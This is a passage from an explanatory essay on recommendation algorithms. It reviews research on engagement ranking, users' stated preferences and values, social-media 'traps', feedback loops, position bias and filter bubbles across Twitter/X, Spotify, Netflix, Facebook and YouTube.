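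The data help most with personalisation. YouTube's early recommendations ranked videos by popularity, so somebody who mostly watched cooking would get the latest sports and music, and few people watched what the page offered. In a September 2026 interview reported by PPC Land, Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, argued that if he would like a video, he should be able to see it even if other people dislike it. The jazz fan in the example above would agree, because her problem was too little personalisation.

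Users can also train the system by ignoring what they would rather not see. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, extends the two-selves model to study how well this works. The reflective self decides whether to engage with an item and the impulsive self decides for how long, so users influence the system mainly by refusing to engage. Refusing a tempting item means giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Shirali finds that users can steer the system only if they plan further ahead than a critical horizon; otherwise, they end up serving its objective. This horizon can be long, but it shrinks a good deal if the platform provides a button that takes a little effort to use and only signals disinterest. The defence is therefore partly right, but it depends on people planning ahead when they are least likely to do so.

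The argument from retention is that people who regret their evenings on an app will eventually stop opening it, so a company that maximises return visits over months should avoid the mistakes of one that maximises minutes today. A YouTube help page lists long-term viewer satisfaction as one of two goals, and Beaupré said in an interview that the system aims at long-term value, judged by whether people come back and feel that the platform met their expectations. PPC Land noted that he gave no supporting data and that the interviewer also worked for YouTube.

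There is some support for this argument. Watch time rose after YouTube demoted tabloid videos, as one would expect if short-run engagement had been reducing long-run use. Kleinberg and colleagues' model also supports it. In their example, welfare per visit equals 10 minus W times the number of items viewed, where W is the value of spending the time each item takes on something else. With six items per visit, people stay away if W is above 1.67. With nine, they stay away if it is above 1.11. As a feed becomes harder to stop viewing, the people whose time is worth most elsewhere leave first, and a company can detect this if it tracks the number of users as well as the time they spend.

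But retention is a proxy too. A return visit shows that the user expected to gain something, or at least not to lose, but not how much. In the table of visits above, the user comes back just as reliably with a welfare of 0 as with a welfare of 5. The platform that drove welfare to zero was already accounting for the risk that the user would leave, and only that risk kept it from pushing welfare lower. A more patient platform wouldn't obviously help the jazz fan either. If she comes back for pop almost as reliably as she would for jazz, the platform can learn little from her return visits about what she is missing.

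People may also return to a service because leaving it has become harder. If their friends organise everything on one app, they may keep using it even though they wish none of them did. Habit has a similar effect, since past use makes future use more likely whether or not the user enjoyed it. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit out of their model but cite work suggesting it plays a major part in overuse. They also cite experiments in which people who had kept returning to social media until researchers asked them to stop seemed no less happy afterwards, and some seemed happier.

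A company that sets retention as its target also risks the failures that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. It can bring people back with notifications, or with a counter that resets to zero if they miss a day, without making the next visit better. Beaupré seems to accept part of this, since he said that no single metric is a good indicator of value and that YouTube uses surveys to separate time spent from satisfaction.

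Retention also measures only the choices of the person who returns. Somebody may enjoy a feed full of insults and come back every day for years, even though it harms the people being insulted.

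## What users say they value and what engagement ranking shows them

A model can show how engagement might mislead a platform, but not how often it does. Finding that out requires measuring what users value separately from what they tap on, usually by asking them.

### Asking about each post

In February 2023, a few weeks before Twitter published its code, Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 US users about the posts in their own feeds (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten posts Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed, as a chronological baseline. Participants then went through the twenty or so posts in random order and reported, for each one,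 which emotions the author expressed, which they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

The engagement ranking showed users angrier posts. The effects below are in standard deviations (SD), where one SD is the typical spread of answers about the chronological posts.

| Engagement ranking compared with chronological feed | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
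| Anger the author expresses | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader feels | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such posts | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Readers also rated the ranked posts as more hostile to the other political side (by 0.24 SD) and said these posts made them feel worse about that side (by 0.17 SD).

The bottom row gives a little support to Twitter's claim that ranking made people more satisfied. Users slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, but the preference reversed for political posts. Twitter's own experiments, which Milli and colleagues cite, had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. Engagement was a weak sign of value across all posts, but among political posts, higher engagement went with lower value.

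Readers of the ranked posts felt slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier and less angry, because a company that tests its rankings for return visits should have discovered that pleasant feeds bring people back.

This comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of ranking. Only the ranked feed included posts from accounts the user didn't follow, so some of the extra anger may have come from those posts. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they had to evaluate every post, including those they would normally have scrolled past.

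### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same posts. They scored each post 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't want more, then kept the ten highest-scoring posts, breaking ties at random. Its posts were happier than those in the engagement-ranked feed, and less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile.

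Almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing posts by the other side. Hostility fell because the feed removed attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between this feed and the engagement-ranked one in how readers felt about either side. A feed like this might be more pleasant to read, but it would show people less of what their opponents say.

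Milli and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on Facebook, in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. They suggest that people may favour their own political group partly by choice, and not just by a reflex that engagement ranking picks up.

The one-sidedness may be avoidable. The new feed had only about twenty posts to draw on, and engagement ranking had chosen half of them, so it may have had few civil posts from the other side to include. Many posts must also have tied, because users had only three possible answers. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, the feed contained much less hostility than either original feed and no longer increased exposure to the reader's own side. This version adds the researchers' own judgement to the users' preferences, though many users might agree with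 it.

These participants said they didn't want to see opposing views, although someone who wanted to impress a researcher would presumably have claimed an interest in them. This is some evidence against the common objection that people give flattering answers to surveys. Platforms also have their own evidence that survey answers contain useful information. Milli and colleagues report that experts from seven platforms agreed at a workshop that using surveys about individual posts in ranking can improve retention, which would be surprising if the answers were mostly noise or vanity.

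### Comparing feeds with people's values

People may want to see a post without thinking that it reflects what matters in life. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied these deeper values in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 US users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A survey recorded each person's values, and a browser extension collected posts from their "For You" feed and their "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts the user has chosen.

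The survey used a scale developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as broad goals that guide people across many situations. His original 1992 theory identified ten values using a questionnaire given to 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries. The refined version arranges 19 values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as caring and dependability, are compatible, while those on opposite sides tend to conflict.

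Epstein's team scored the posts using a method described in an earlier paper, *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025). They had 1,079 people rate 5,211 posts from 0 to 6 for how strongly each expressed the 19 values. They then trained a language model on the posts that raters agreed about most, and adjusted its scores for each reader based on their answers to 25 calibration questions.

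The raters often disagreed. Everyone thought that a post saying "Not all disabilities are visible!" expressed concern for others but not tradition, and they were divided on whether it expressed humility. The average rank correlation between two people's ratings of a post was 0.201, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation between the adjusted model's ratings and people's ratings was 0.334, so people agreed with the model more than with each other.

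These figures make the disagreement look somewhat worse than it is. If two raters each see a faint trace of one value in a post, but not the same one, their correlation is about −0.05 even though they agree on the other 17. Random scoring errors would tend to pull correlations towards zero, so they wouldn't explain a clearly negative result. Bias is more of a concern, because for eight of the 19 values, people who held the value were more likely to see it in a post. That could make the accounts people follow look closer to their values than they are. It should matter less for the ranking analysis, which compares posts that the same user could have seen.

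Epstein and colleagues measured amplification by checking which posts reached "For You", counting only posts from followed accounts. Strangers' posts therefore can't explain the result, though they might explain Milli and colleagues' result. A positive coefficient in the table means that posts expressing the values more strongly were more likely to reach "For You".

| Group of values | Examples | Amplification coefficient |
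|---|---|---|
| Conservation | Tradition, rule conformity, security | +0.133 |
| Openness to change | Independent thought, stimulation | +0.034 |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, dominance | −0.036 |
| Self-transcendence | Caring, tolerance, protecting nature | −0.054 |

"Conservation" here means preserving the social order and has nothing to do with nature.

The researchers then compared the order in which each person ranked the values with the order in which X amplified them. The rank correlation is

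ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1)),

where n is the number of values. Suppose a user ranks four values in the order caring, tolerance, achievement, tradition, and X amplifies them in the order tradition, tolerance, caring, achievement. The differences in rank are 2, 0, 1 and 3, and their squares add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/60 = −0.4.

Across the 19 values, users' values had an average correlation of 0.302 with the posts of the accounts they followed, but −0.150 with what X amplified from those accounts. By a rough conversion, for two of a user's values picked at random, about 55% of the time X gives the larger boost to the one the user cares about less. This effect is small, but a ranking that served people's values should have produced a positive correlation, especially as users had already chosen accounts whose posts tended to match their values. In related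 work, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.06) between the engagement-ranked order of posts and an order based on values that users had chosen.

Users didn't notice how far the ranking had diverged from their values. When Epstein and colleagues asked users what they thought X was amplifying, their answers correlated slightly positively with their own values.

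The paper appears to compare everyone's values with a single set of amplification coefficients, estimated across the whole sample. If so, the −0.150 shows that X's ranking has a general tilt that suits some people less than others, not that X has learned what each user opposes and serves more of it. The 19 coefficients are also not separate findings. Values that are close together in the circle often occur in the same posts, so the researchers reduced them to four combined dimensions, which kept 90% of the variation, and calculated the coefficients from those.

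Holding a value is also different from wanting to read about it. Someone who ranks security near the bottom of the list may still want to know about a gas leak in the next street. Milli and colleagues avoided this problem by asking users whether they wanted to see similar posts, and they found a milder result for posts in general. The two studies' results are most similar for politics.

### Replies and the difference between parties

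The misalignment mainly affected Democrats. The average correlation between personal values and amplification was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. In a preregistered replication, it was −0.199 for Democrats and +0.037 for Republicans. The result for Democrats therefore seems reliable, while the ranking looks roughly neutral for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. Their extension recorded what people did in the 24 hours after the feeds were collected, and they compared the values in those posts with the users' own:

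| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People mostly repost and like what fits their values, but they also reply to argue. Under the 2023 weights, a predicted reply counted as much as 27 likes, so a few argumentative replies could outweigh many likes. If Democrats on X see more posts they object to and reply to them, the system may learn to show them more such posts.

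The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The data on individual behaviour cover 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies split between two parties. Epstein and colleagues say that the mechanism still needs a causal test with a larger sample. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from the university institute that partly funded the work, goes beyond the data in saying that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Epstein and colleagues found the opposite for likes and reposts, which made up over 90% of the engagement they recorded.

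A general tilt towards conservation values could also produce a party gap without any replies, because Republicans tend to hold those values more strongly, but this doesn't explain why X would have such a tilt. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues reanalysed Milli and colleagues' data and found that engagement ranking made right-leaning accounts more visible to Democrats, Republicans and independents. The advantage disappeared once they accounted for verification status, how agitating an account's posts were and whether Elon Musk had replied to or reposted it. In a politically balanced group of 376 people, Musk's posts appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 and the engagement-ranked feeds of 179. These data are from early 2023, over a year before Epstein and colleagues collected theirs, but they suggest that accounts can gain reach through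 their style and connections without the system favouring a party as such.

Epstein offered two possible explanations in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) but declined to choose between them. He said there might be more right-wing content on X, or Democrats might be more inclined to engage with posts they disagree with.

It is also unclear whether a feed should match its user's values. A person who replies to a false claim about vaccines may consider that reply the most useful thing they did on X that day, but it adds to the reply count just as an argument they regret would. Epstein told 404 Media that "value echo chambers" were a frightening possibility. He said he had no data but guessed that many people want to see diverse content, and noted that this wish may not correspond to any of the 19 values. This is a serious gap in the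 measure, because a user who strongly wants to hear from opponents would look badly served by the feed they wanted. Milli and colleagues found that users wanted fewer of the political posts chosen for them, which suggests that people who want to hear from opponents are not typical.

### X's response

X didn't answer 404 Media's request for comment, but Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded in a post. He confirmed that the system had once favoured replies and that angry replies had caused people to see more ragebait (posts that provoke anger to get a reaction), but said this was "no longer true". He said that in July 2026 X gave its reply prediction a "15x boost" for posts by friends, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

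Bier concedes in his post the mechanism that Epstein and colleagues could only suggest, and he was in a position to know. His claim about the remedy is harder to accept. When he announced the change in July, he called it "a small tweak" (quoted in Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, 2026). The August code added fifteen points to the reply weight for a mutual's post, which quadrupled it, so Bier may have been describing the amount added. A reply to anyone else's post still had ten times the weight of a like.

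No outside researcher appears to have checked the order-of-magnitude figure, and Bier didn't say how X measured ragebait. The closest thing to a test is in the blog post *twitter thoughts for you*, which reports that posts from people the writer follows rose from 27% to 37% of the first 300 items in his feed. This covers only one person's feed and doesn't measure how angry the posts were. A proper check would repeat Epstein and colleagues' survey on current feeds, because their 2024 data can't show the effect of a change made in 2026.

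### Use that people regret

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually want with recommendations based on what they would ideally want. People were more likely to choose the items that matched their actual preferences, and enjoyed them more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. This fits the two-selves model and gives some support to the argument that regret eventually leads users to leave a platform, though people who say they would use a service less may not leave it.

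Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for evidence that people stay on a service they would rather be without because everyone else is there. They asked more than 1,000 US college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, and used real money to discourage careless answers. The researchers would later draw an offer at random, and a student would receive it only if it was at least the amount they had asked for. A student who would accept $50 therefore gained nothing by asking for $70, and might miss an offer of $60.

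The researchers asked the question in three ways. In the first, everyone else kept their accounts. In the second, all the other participating students at the university had also been offered money to leave. In the third, the student chose whether everyone taking part, themselves included, would deactivate together.

| Average value to current users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
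| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed if others were also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Value of having the platform on campus at all | −$24 | −$6 |

The minus signs mean the average user would pay for everyone to leave. Bursztyn and colleagues found that 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay for this. They call this a product market trap, in which people use a product they would prefer did not exist.

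The payment someone needs to leave a platform while others stay is the value of using it minus the value of being the one person without it, with both measured against a world where nobody has it. For TikTok, that payment is $55 and using the platform is worth −$24, so being the one person without it must be worth −24 − 55 = −$79. A student loses $24 by using TikTok and $79 by abstaining alone, so using it is the sensible choice and doesn't require a lapse of self-control. In a later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report that fear of missing out was the most common reason people gave for using a platform they wished everyone could switch off. It was the main reason for 76% of such Instagram users and 40% of such TikTok users.

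This weakens the case for treating return visits as a sign of satisfaction, but it provides much less evidence about ranking. A chronological Instagram would still show students photographs of parties they weren't invited to, and might be just as much of a trap. Bursztyn and colleagues argue that companies gain from making life worse for non-users, and so have a reason to build features that increase the fear of missing out, but their experiment didn't vary any features.

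The sample may also be skewed, because only 57% of those who started the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who started the Instagram one, agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people willing to give up an app may like it less than others do. The students also knew that the joint deactivation would go ahead only if enough of their university signed up, and in the Instagram survey they put the chance of this at about 45% on average. Those who thought it more likely gave the platform an even lower value, so doubt about whether it would happen probably made the results look milder.

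The students might also have been expressing a dislike of technology companies, or of other people staring at their phones. To test this, Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps, and found that people placed a high value on having them around. This result makes a flaw in the procedure unlikely, but it does less to rule out dislike as an explanation, since few people resent map apps.

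When the researchers asked participants directly whether they would prefer to live in a world without each platform, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. By this measure Instagram looks more unwelcome than TikTok, the reverse of the result when money was involved. This may be partly because a month's break shared with classmates is quite different from a world in which TikTok never existed. Participants' answers to the two questions were still highly correlated. Such surveys seem better at identifying which users are unhappy with a platform than at estimating how many are.

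## How learning from its own results narrows what a system shows

Surveys of people's feeds capture a recommendation system at a single moment, but the system keeps learning through a feedback loop. It shows users items and records which ones they click, play or ignore. The company then retrains the model on those records, and the model picks more items like the ones users clicked or played. An item the system never showed leaves no record, so the model can't learn that someone would have liked it.

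A click may reflect what the user likes or only what the system showed them, and the record looks the same in both cases. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) call this problem algorithmic confounding in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*.

The loop can concentrate everybody's attention on a few popular items, give one user increasingly similar items, or make different users' choices more alike. These three kinds of narrowing don't always occur together. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which four users each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. If a system gets all four to consume both A and B, each user has twice the variety, but the group now consumes two items instead of four and everyone's choices are identical. Users can also become alike without any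 concentration. If half of a site's users play only A and B and the other half play only C and D, all four items are equally popular, yet each user's choices are the same as those of half the site. People who disagree about whether recommendation systems reduce diversity have often measured different things.

### How a small lead becomes permanent

Suppose a page lists two equally good items, A and B, and every visitor clicks one of them. The top slot draws 70% of clicks because people look there first, and the system gives that slot to whichever item has more past clicks. If A gets slightly ahead by luck and stays ahead, it will get about 700 of the next 1,000 clicks and B about 300. A model trained on these clicks will score A as better than B.

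B can catch up only by luck. If it is k clicks behind, the chance that it ever draws level is (0.3/0.7)^k, which is 43% for one click but only 1.4% for five. The first few visitors therefore largely settle the order for later ones, and with different early visitors B could just as easily have won.

The loop can also keep a worse item on top. Suppose B is twice as appealing as A, meaning it would get twice as many clicks in an equally good slot. With A on top, the clicks split in the ratio 0.7 × 1 to 0.3 × 2, so A gets 54% and B gets 46%. B stays in second place, and would have to be more than 2.33 times as appealing as A (0.7 divided by 0.3) to overtake it.

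One remedy is to correct for position by dividing each item's clicks by the share its slot normally draws:

| Per 1,000 visits, with A on top | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good: clicks | 700 | 300 |
| Equally good: corrected | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B twice as appealing: clicks | 538 | 462 |
| B twice as appealing: corrected | 769 | 1,538 |

The corrected figures recover the true ratio in both cases. But to make this correction, the platform has to know that the top slot draws 70% of clicks, and the most reliable way to find out is to shuffle the order for some visitors. The correction is also noisy for items far down a list, because a single click in a slot that normally draws 0.5% counts as 200. The correction does nothing for items the system never shows.

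Random exploration, which means showing some items regardless of their predicted engagement, deals with that last problem. If the order were random on every visit, two equally good items would get about 500 clicks each. Most platforms would want to randomise far fewer visits, and the benefit then depends on how they use the results. If B is twice as appealing as A and one visit in ten has a random order, B gets about 64% of the clicks on the random visits but only 48% overall. A system that ranks by total clicks would keep A first, while one that compares clicks from the random visits separately would soon put B first. For B to overtake A in a ranking by total clicks, slightly more than one visit in five would have to be random.

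*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) makes a related argument for whole systems. In its example, a film recommender that learns from its own suggestions wrongly infers that two users have the same tastes, while one that recommends at random doesn't. The paper proposes estimating how a recommendation changes a user's ratings, instead of treating the logged ratings as if the system had not influenced them.

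Ranking rules that correct for exposure may spread attention more evenly but also make outcomes less predictable. This is the central hypothesis of a field experiment that Gaffney and colleagues (2026) registered in *A Parallel-World Experiment on Ranking Rules, Quality Allocation, Concentration, and Path Dependence*. The experiment was to run on a news feed from June to September 2026, with about 9,000 expected users. They planned to compare a rule based on interactions with two rules based on interactions per view, and to run each rule in three separate "worlds", so that users in one world don't affect rankings in another. If the same post does well in one world and badly in another under the same rule, luck must account for much of the difference. The hypothesis is plausible because a new post with one like from two views has a high rate based on very little evidence.

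### What happens to simulated users

Chaney and colleagues simulated the loop with 100 users whose tastes never changed, so any narrowing had to come from the system. Ten new items arrived in each round. Each user picked one item based on their own preferences and its place in the list, where second place carried about 57% of the weight of first. They compared four common kinds of recommender with one that recommended at random and an ideal one that knew every user's tastes.

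Chaney and colleagues measured sameness by taking pairs of similar users and dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number at least one of them had consumed. Two users who have each watched ten films, five of them in common, score 5/15, or 0.33. Some overlap is desirable because people with similar tastes should end up with similar films, so they measured how far the overlap exceeded what the ideal recommender produced.

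When each system was trained only once, users became slightly too similar and then drifted back. When the systems were retrained every round, all except the random one kept pushing users' similarity further above the ideal level, without a matching gain in how much users got from their choices. The users who lost the most tended to be those whose behaviour had moved closest to their neighbours'.

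Matrix factorization compresses the table of who consumed what into a few underlying tastes. It made users about as similar to each other as a system that matched items by their attributes did, but it spread consumption less evenly across items. In a preliminary test, weighting the data to correct it made users less alike and better off.

The loop also distorts the tests engineers use to choose between systems. They often judge a new model by how well it predicts past behaviour, but the old system influenced that behaviour. Chaney and colleagues point out that such tests favour models resembling the one that produced the data. A company could therefore keep its old recommender because a better one scored lower on the test.

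*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) examines how compression affects people with unusual tastes. If a small group's tastes differ greatly from the majority's, they account for little of the overall pattern, and a system that explores too little may discard them. It then recommends popular items to everyone, as with the earlier example of the jazz fan who keeps getting chart pop.

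Users sometimes try to correct this themselves. In the same paper's survey of 100 people, 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what others saw. Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea with data from the book site Goodreads. A recommender trained on the original data mostly offered popular books to readers with niche tastes. They then simulated a campaign in which 80% of mainstream readers each added a niche book to their shelves. Recommendations for the niche readers improved considerably, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Few real campaigns could recruit 80% of mainstream readers, but a platform could give niche books extra weight without their help.

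These studies hold users' tastes fixed, but Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) let them change in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. In their simulation, clicking an item moves a user's interest in it by a small amount, and ignoring it moves that interest by the same amount in the opposite direction. They call the process degenerate if the user's interests can end up arbitrarily far from where they started.

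The system chose five items at a time from a pool of 100. Under four of the five selection methods, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the same five. Random selection changed the user's interests much more slowly. Perfect information about those interests worsened the narrowing, because a system with that information will keep reinforcing what the user likes most.

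Adding a little random exploration to the system with perfect knowledge sped up the narrowing, because the system found items that reinforced interest even more strongly. Adding more slowed the narrowing down. The best protection was to keep exploring while the pool of items grew at a steady rate, so that no item had to be shown repeatedly. New items would help only if they differed from the old ones, which is less certain if machines write many of them.

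Jiang and colleagues prove that interests drift without limit under fairly mild conditions, but one of those conditions is that strong interests tend to grow stronger with exposure. People also get bored, and someone who has heard a song forty times in a week may never want to hear it again. Whether reinforcement or boredom is stronger is a question about people that can't be settled mathematically.

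### Music, podcasts and films

In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) looked at the music that over 100 million subscribers played in July 2019. They used 850 million playlists to position every song in a 40-dimensional space, with songs that people put together placed close to each other. A listener's score is the average similarity between the songs they played and the centre of their listening, so lower scores mean more variety. Someone who plays one song all month scores 1, and someone who divides the month between two unrelated songs scores about 0.71.

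For the vast majority of listeners, the music they chose themselves was more varied than the music Spotify chose for them. Those who had broadened their listening since July 2018 had done so by playing more of their own choices and fewer of Spotify's. At similar levels of activity, people with varied tastes were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave the service, and free users with varied tastes were up to 35 points more likely to start paying.

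Anderson and colleagues do not claim that recommendations caused the narrowing. People may choose a radio station when they want more of the same and search for music themselves when they want a change. Likewise, people who listen to varied music may be those who love music and would have stayed with the service anyway.

They also counted playlists compiled by editors as music that Spotify had lined up. That could matter, because *Follow the guides* (2021), a study of music streaming, found that algorithmic and editorial recommendations can have opposite effects on variety, depending on the listener. The study also found that French radio stations were usually more repetitive than streaming users' listening, but often played more songs by less popular artists. Recommendations that are narrower than a listener's own choices may therefore still be broader, in some respects, than what people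 heard before streaming.

Anderson and colleagues' data give some evidence on whether listeners' tastes keep narrowing. The correlation between listeners' variety scores in one month and the next was 0.72, and after a year it was still 0.56, so large individual changes seem uncommon. But the scores compared each listener with others who were equally active, so they wouldn't reveal a decline that affected everyone equally.

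An experiment by Holtz and colleagues gives better evidence of cause. In April and May 2019, they randomly assigned 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast there to one of two versions of a shelf called "Podcasts to Try". One version held the ten most popular podcasts among people of the subscriber's gender, age group and country, while the other held ten that a neural network chose using the subscriber's music history.

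| Personalised shelf compared with popular shelf | Change |
|---|---|
| Podcasts streamed per user | +28.9% |
| Variety within each listener's podcasts | −11.5% |
| Differences between listeners | +6.0% |

The measure of variety was entropy, which is 0 for someone who listens only to comedy and about 0.69 for someone who splits their time evenly between comedy and sport. Personalisation narrowed individuals' listening and made listeners less alike, the reverse of the four-user example.

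The result for individual variety is less certain than the other two. It covers only people who played a podcast, and the personalised shelf led more people to play one, so the two groups of listeners may have differed. To address this, Holtz and colleagues estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast whichever shelf they saw, and variety fell for them too. But a podcast could carry several category labels, so some of the fall may have come from people choosing podcasts with fewer labels.

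The experiment tested personalisation, not the feedback loop. Spotify chose the ten podcasts before the experiment began, never updated them, and removed the shelf once the user had played or followed a podcast. If a single set of suggestions can narrow listening, repeated retraining might narrow it further. It might also broaden listening, if the system learns over time that the user also likes history, but two weeks of fixed suggestions can't show which would happen. The effect reached other parts of the app, where people streamed 10.5% more podcasts and variety was 3.3% lower, though some people may have gone back to a podcast they had found on the shelf.

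In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2026), Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues studied concentration at Netflix. They fitted a model of viewing to data on about 2 million US users and 7,000 titles, then simulated replacing Netflix's current recommender with a simpler one.

| Replacement | Engagement | Concentration index | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
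| Most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

The concentration index is the sum of the squares of each title's share of viewing. It is 0.1 if ten titles share viewing equally and 1 if everyone watches the same title. A rise of 42.5% is like cutting the number of equally popular titles by 30%. The Gini coefficient, which measures how unequal the shares are, hardly changed. By the concentration index, Netflix's current system spreads viewing much more widely than a popularity list would, and nearly as widely as chance would.

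Zielnicki and colleagues checked their model against an experiment that randomly made some kinds of title more prominent. The model's predictions of which titles people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with their actual choices. This supports its predictions about substitution between titles, but the researchers didn't test the older recommenders on viewers. They also used a basic, untuned version of the matrix factorization system, which probably made the current recommender look better by comparison. All but one of the researchers worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it, and the other had been a paid contractor.

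The Spotify and Netflix results appear to contradict Chaney and colleagues, who found that recommenders make people too much alike. This may be because Chaney and colleagues compared each system with an ideal one, while the companies' researchers mainly compared personalisation with showing everyone the same popular items. A system can easily do better than the popularity list and still fall well short of the ideal. The Netflix simulation also swaps one set of recommendations for another without tracking what happens as each system retrains on its own results.

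### Do people live in filter bubbles?

The usual worry among writers on politics is the filter bubble, a term Eli Pariser popularised in 2011 for the idea that personalisation surrounds people with content they already agree with. This worry combines a claim about what people see with a claim about how it affects their thinking. Jiang and colleagues separate the two, using "filter bubble" for a system's limited selection and "echo chamber" for the way repeated exposure reinforces a user's interests.

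The best evidence on exposure comes from Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. They used data on all active adult US Facebook users in the summer of 2020 and classified friends, pages and groups as liberal, conservative or neither. For the median user, 50.4% of the content they saw came from sources that shared their politics and 14.7% from sources with opposing politics. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Political posts made up only about 7% of what the median user saw, and news made up a similar share.

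So most people on Facebook saw far more from their own side than from the other, but few saw only their own side. These figures don't measure how much of the imbalance came from ranking. People choose their friends and the pages they follow, and a chronological feed from the same sources might have been about as one-sided.

Nyhan and colleagues then tested whether a less one-sided feed would change people's minds. For three months around the 2020 election, they moved posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of a randomly chosen half of 23,377 volunteers.

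| Average share of posts seen | Usual feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| From the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| From neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.15% | 2.81% |
| From repeat sources of misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |

This had no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes, including ideological extremity, belief in false claims and affective polarization (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other). The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, which is about enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 55th. They also found no effect in any of the subgroups they had planned to examine.

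Nyhan and other academics worked on the study with researchers from Meta, Facebook's owner. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta couldn't block publication. The null result seems solid for adults who had mostly been using Facebook for years, over three months during an election in which few people were likely to change their minds. Adding like-minded posts might have a larger effect than removing them, but the researchers chose not to test that for ethical reasons.

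People in the changed group were more likely than the others to react to the like-minded posts they did see, and less likely to react to each post from the other side. A system left to learn from those reactions would probably have started to bring the like-minded posts back.

To separate what YouTube recommends from what viewers choose, Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real people and then had them follow YouTube's recommendations. According to The Brighter Side of News' *YouTube's algorithm isn't radicalizing people, study finds*, these accounts watched less partisan content on average than the real people did. When an account switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations became moderate after about 30 videos, while the homepage took longer. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes co-author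 Manoel Ribeiro as saying that anyone following the algorithm at random "probably would consume less radical content" than they usually do.

This is good evidence that viewers' own choices drive much of their partisan viewing. It is weaker evidence that the system is harmless, because earlier recommendations may have helped form the tastes people brought to the test. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, describe a conflicting audit by Haroon and colleagues, who used 100,000 automated accounts and argued that YouTube directs right-wing users to extreme content. Both findings could be true if YouTube recommends extreme videos to these users, but fewer than they would pick for themselves. An average can also hide a small group that the system serves very badly. In Paul's *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*,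 researchers warn that even slight amplification could do damage across an audience as large as YouTube's.

To measure how recommendations affect opinions, Liu and colleagues built a site that resembled YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Participants began with one video and then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five in total. For some participants, most recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched. For others, the recommendations were split equally between the two sides. The slanted recommendations were more one-sided than YouTube's.

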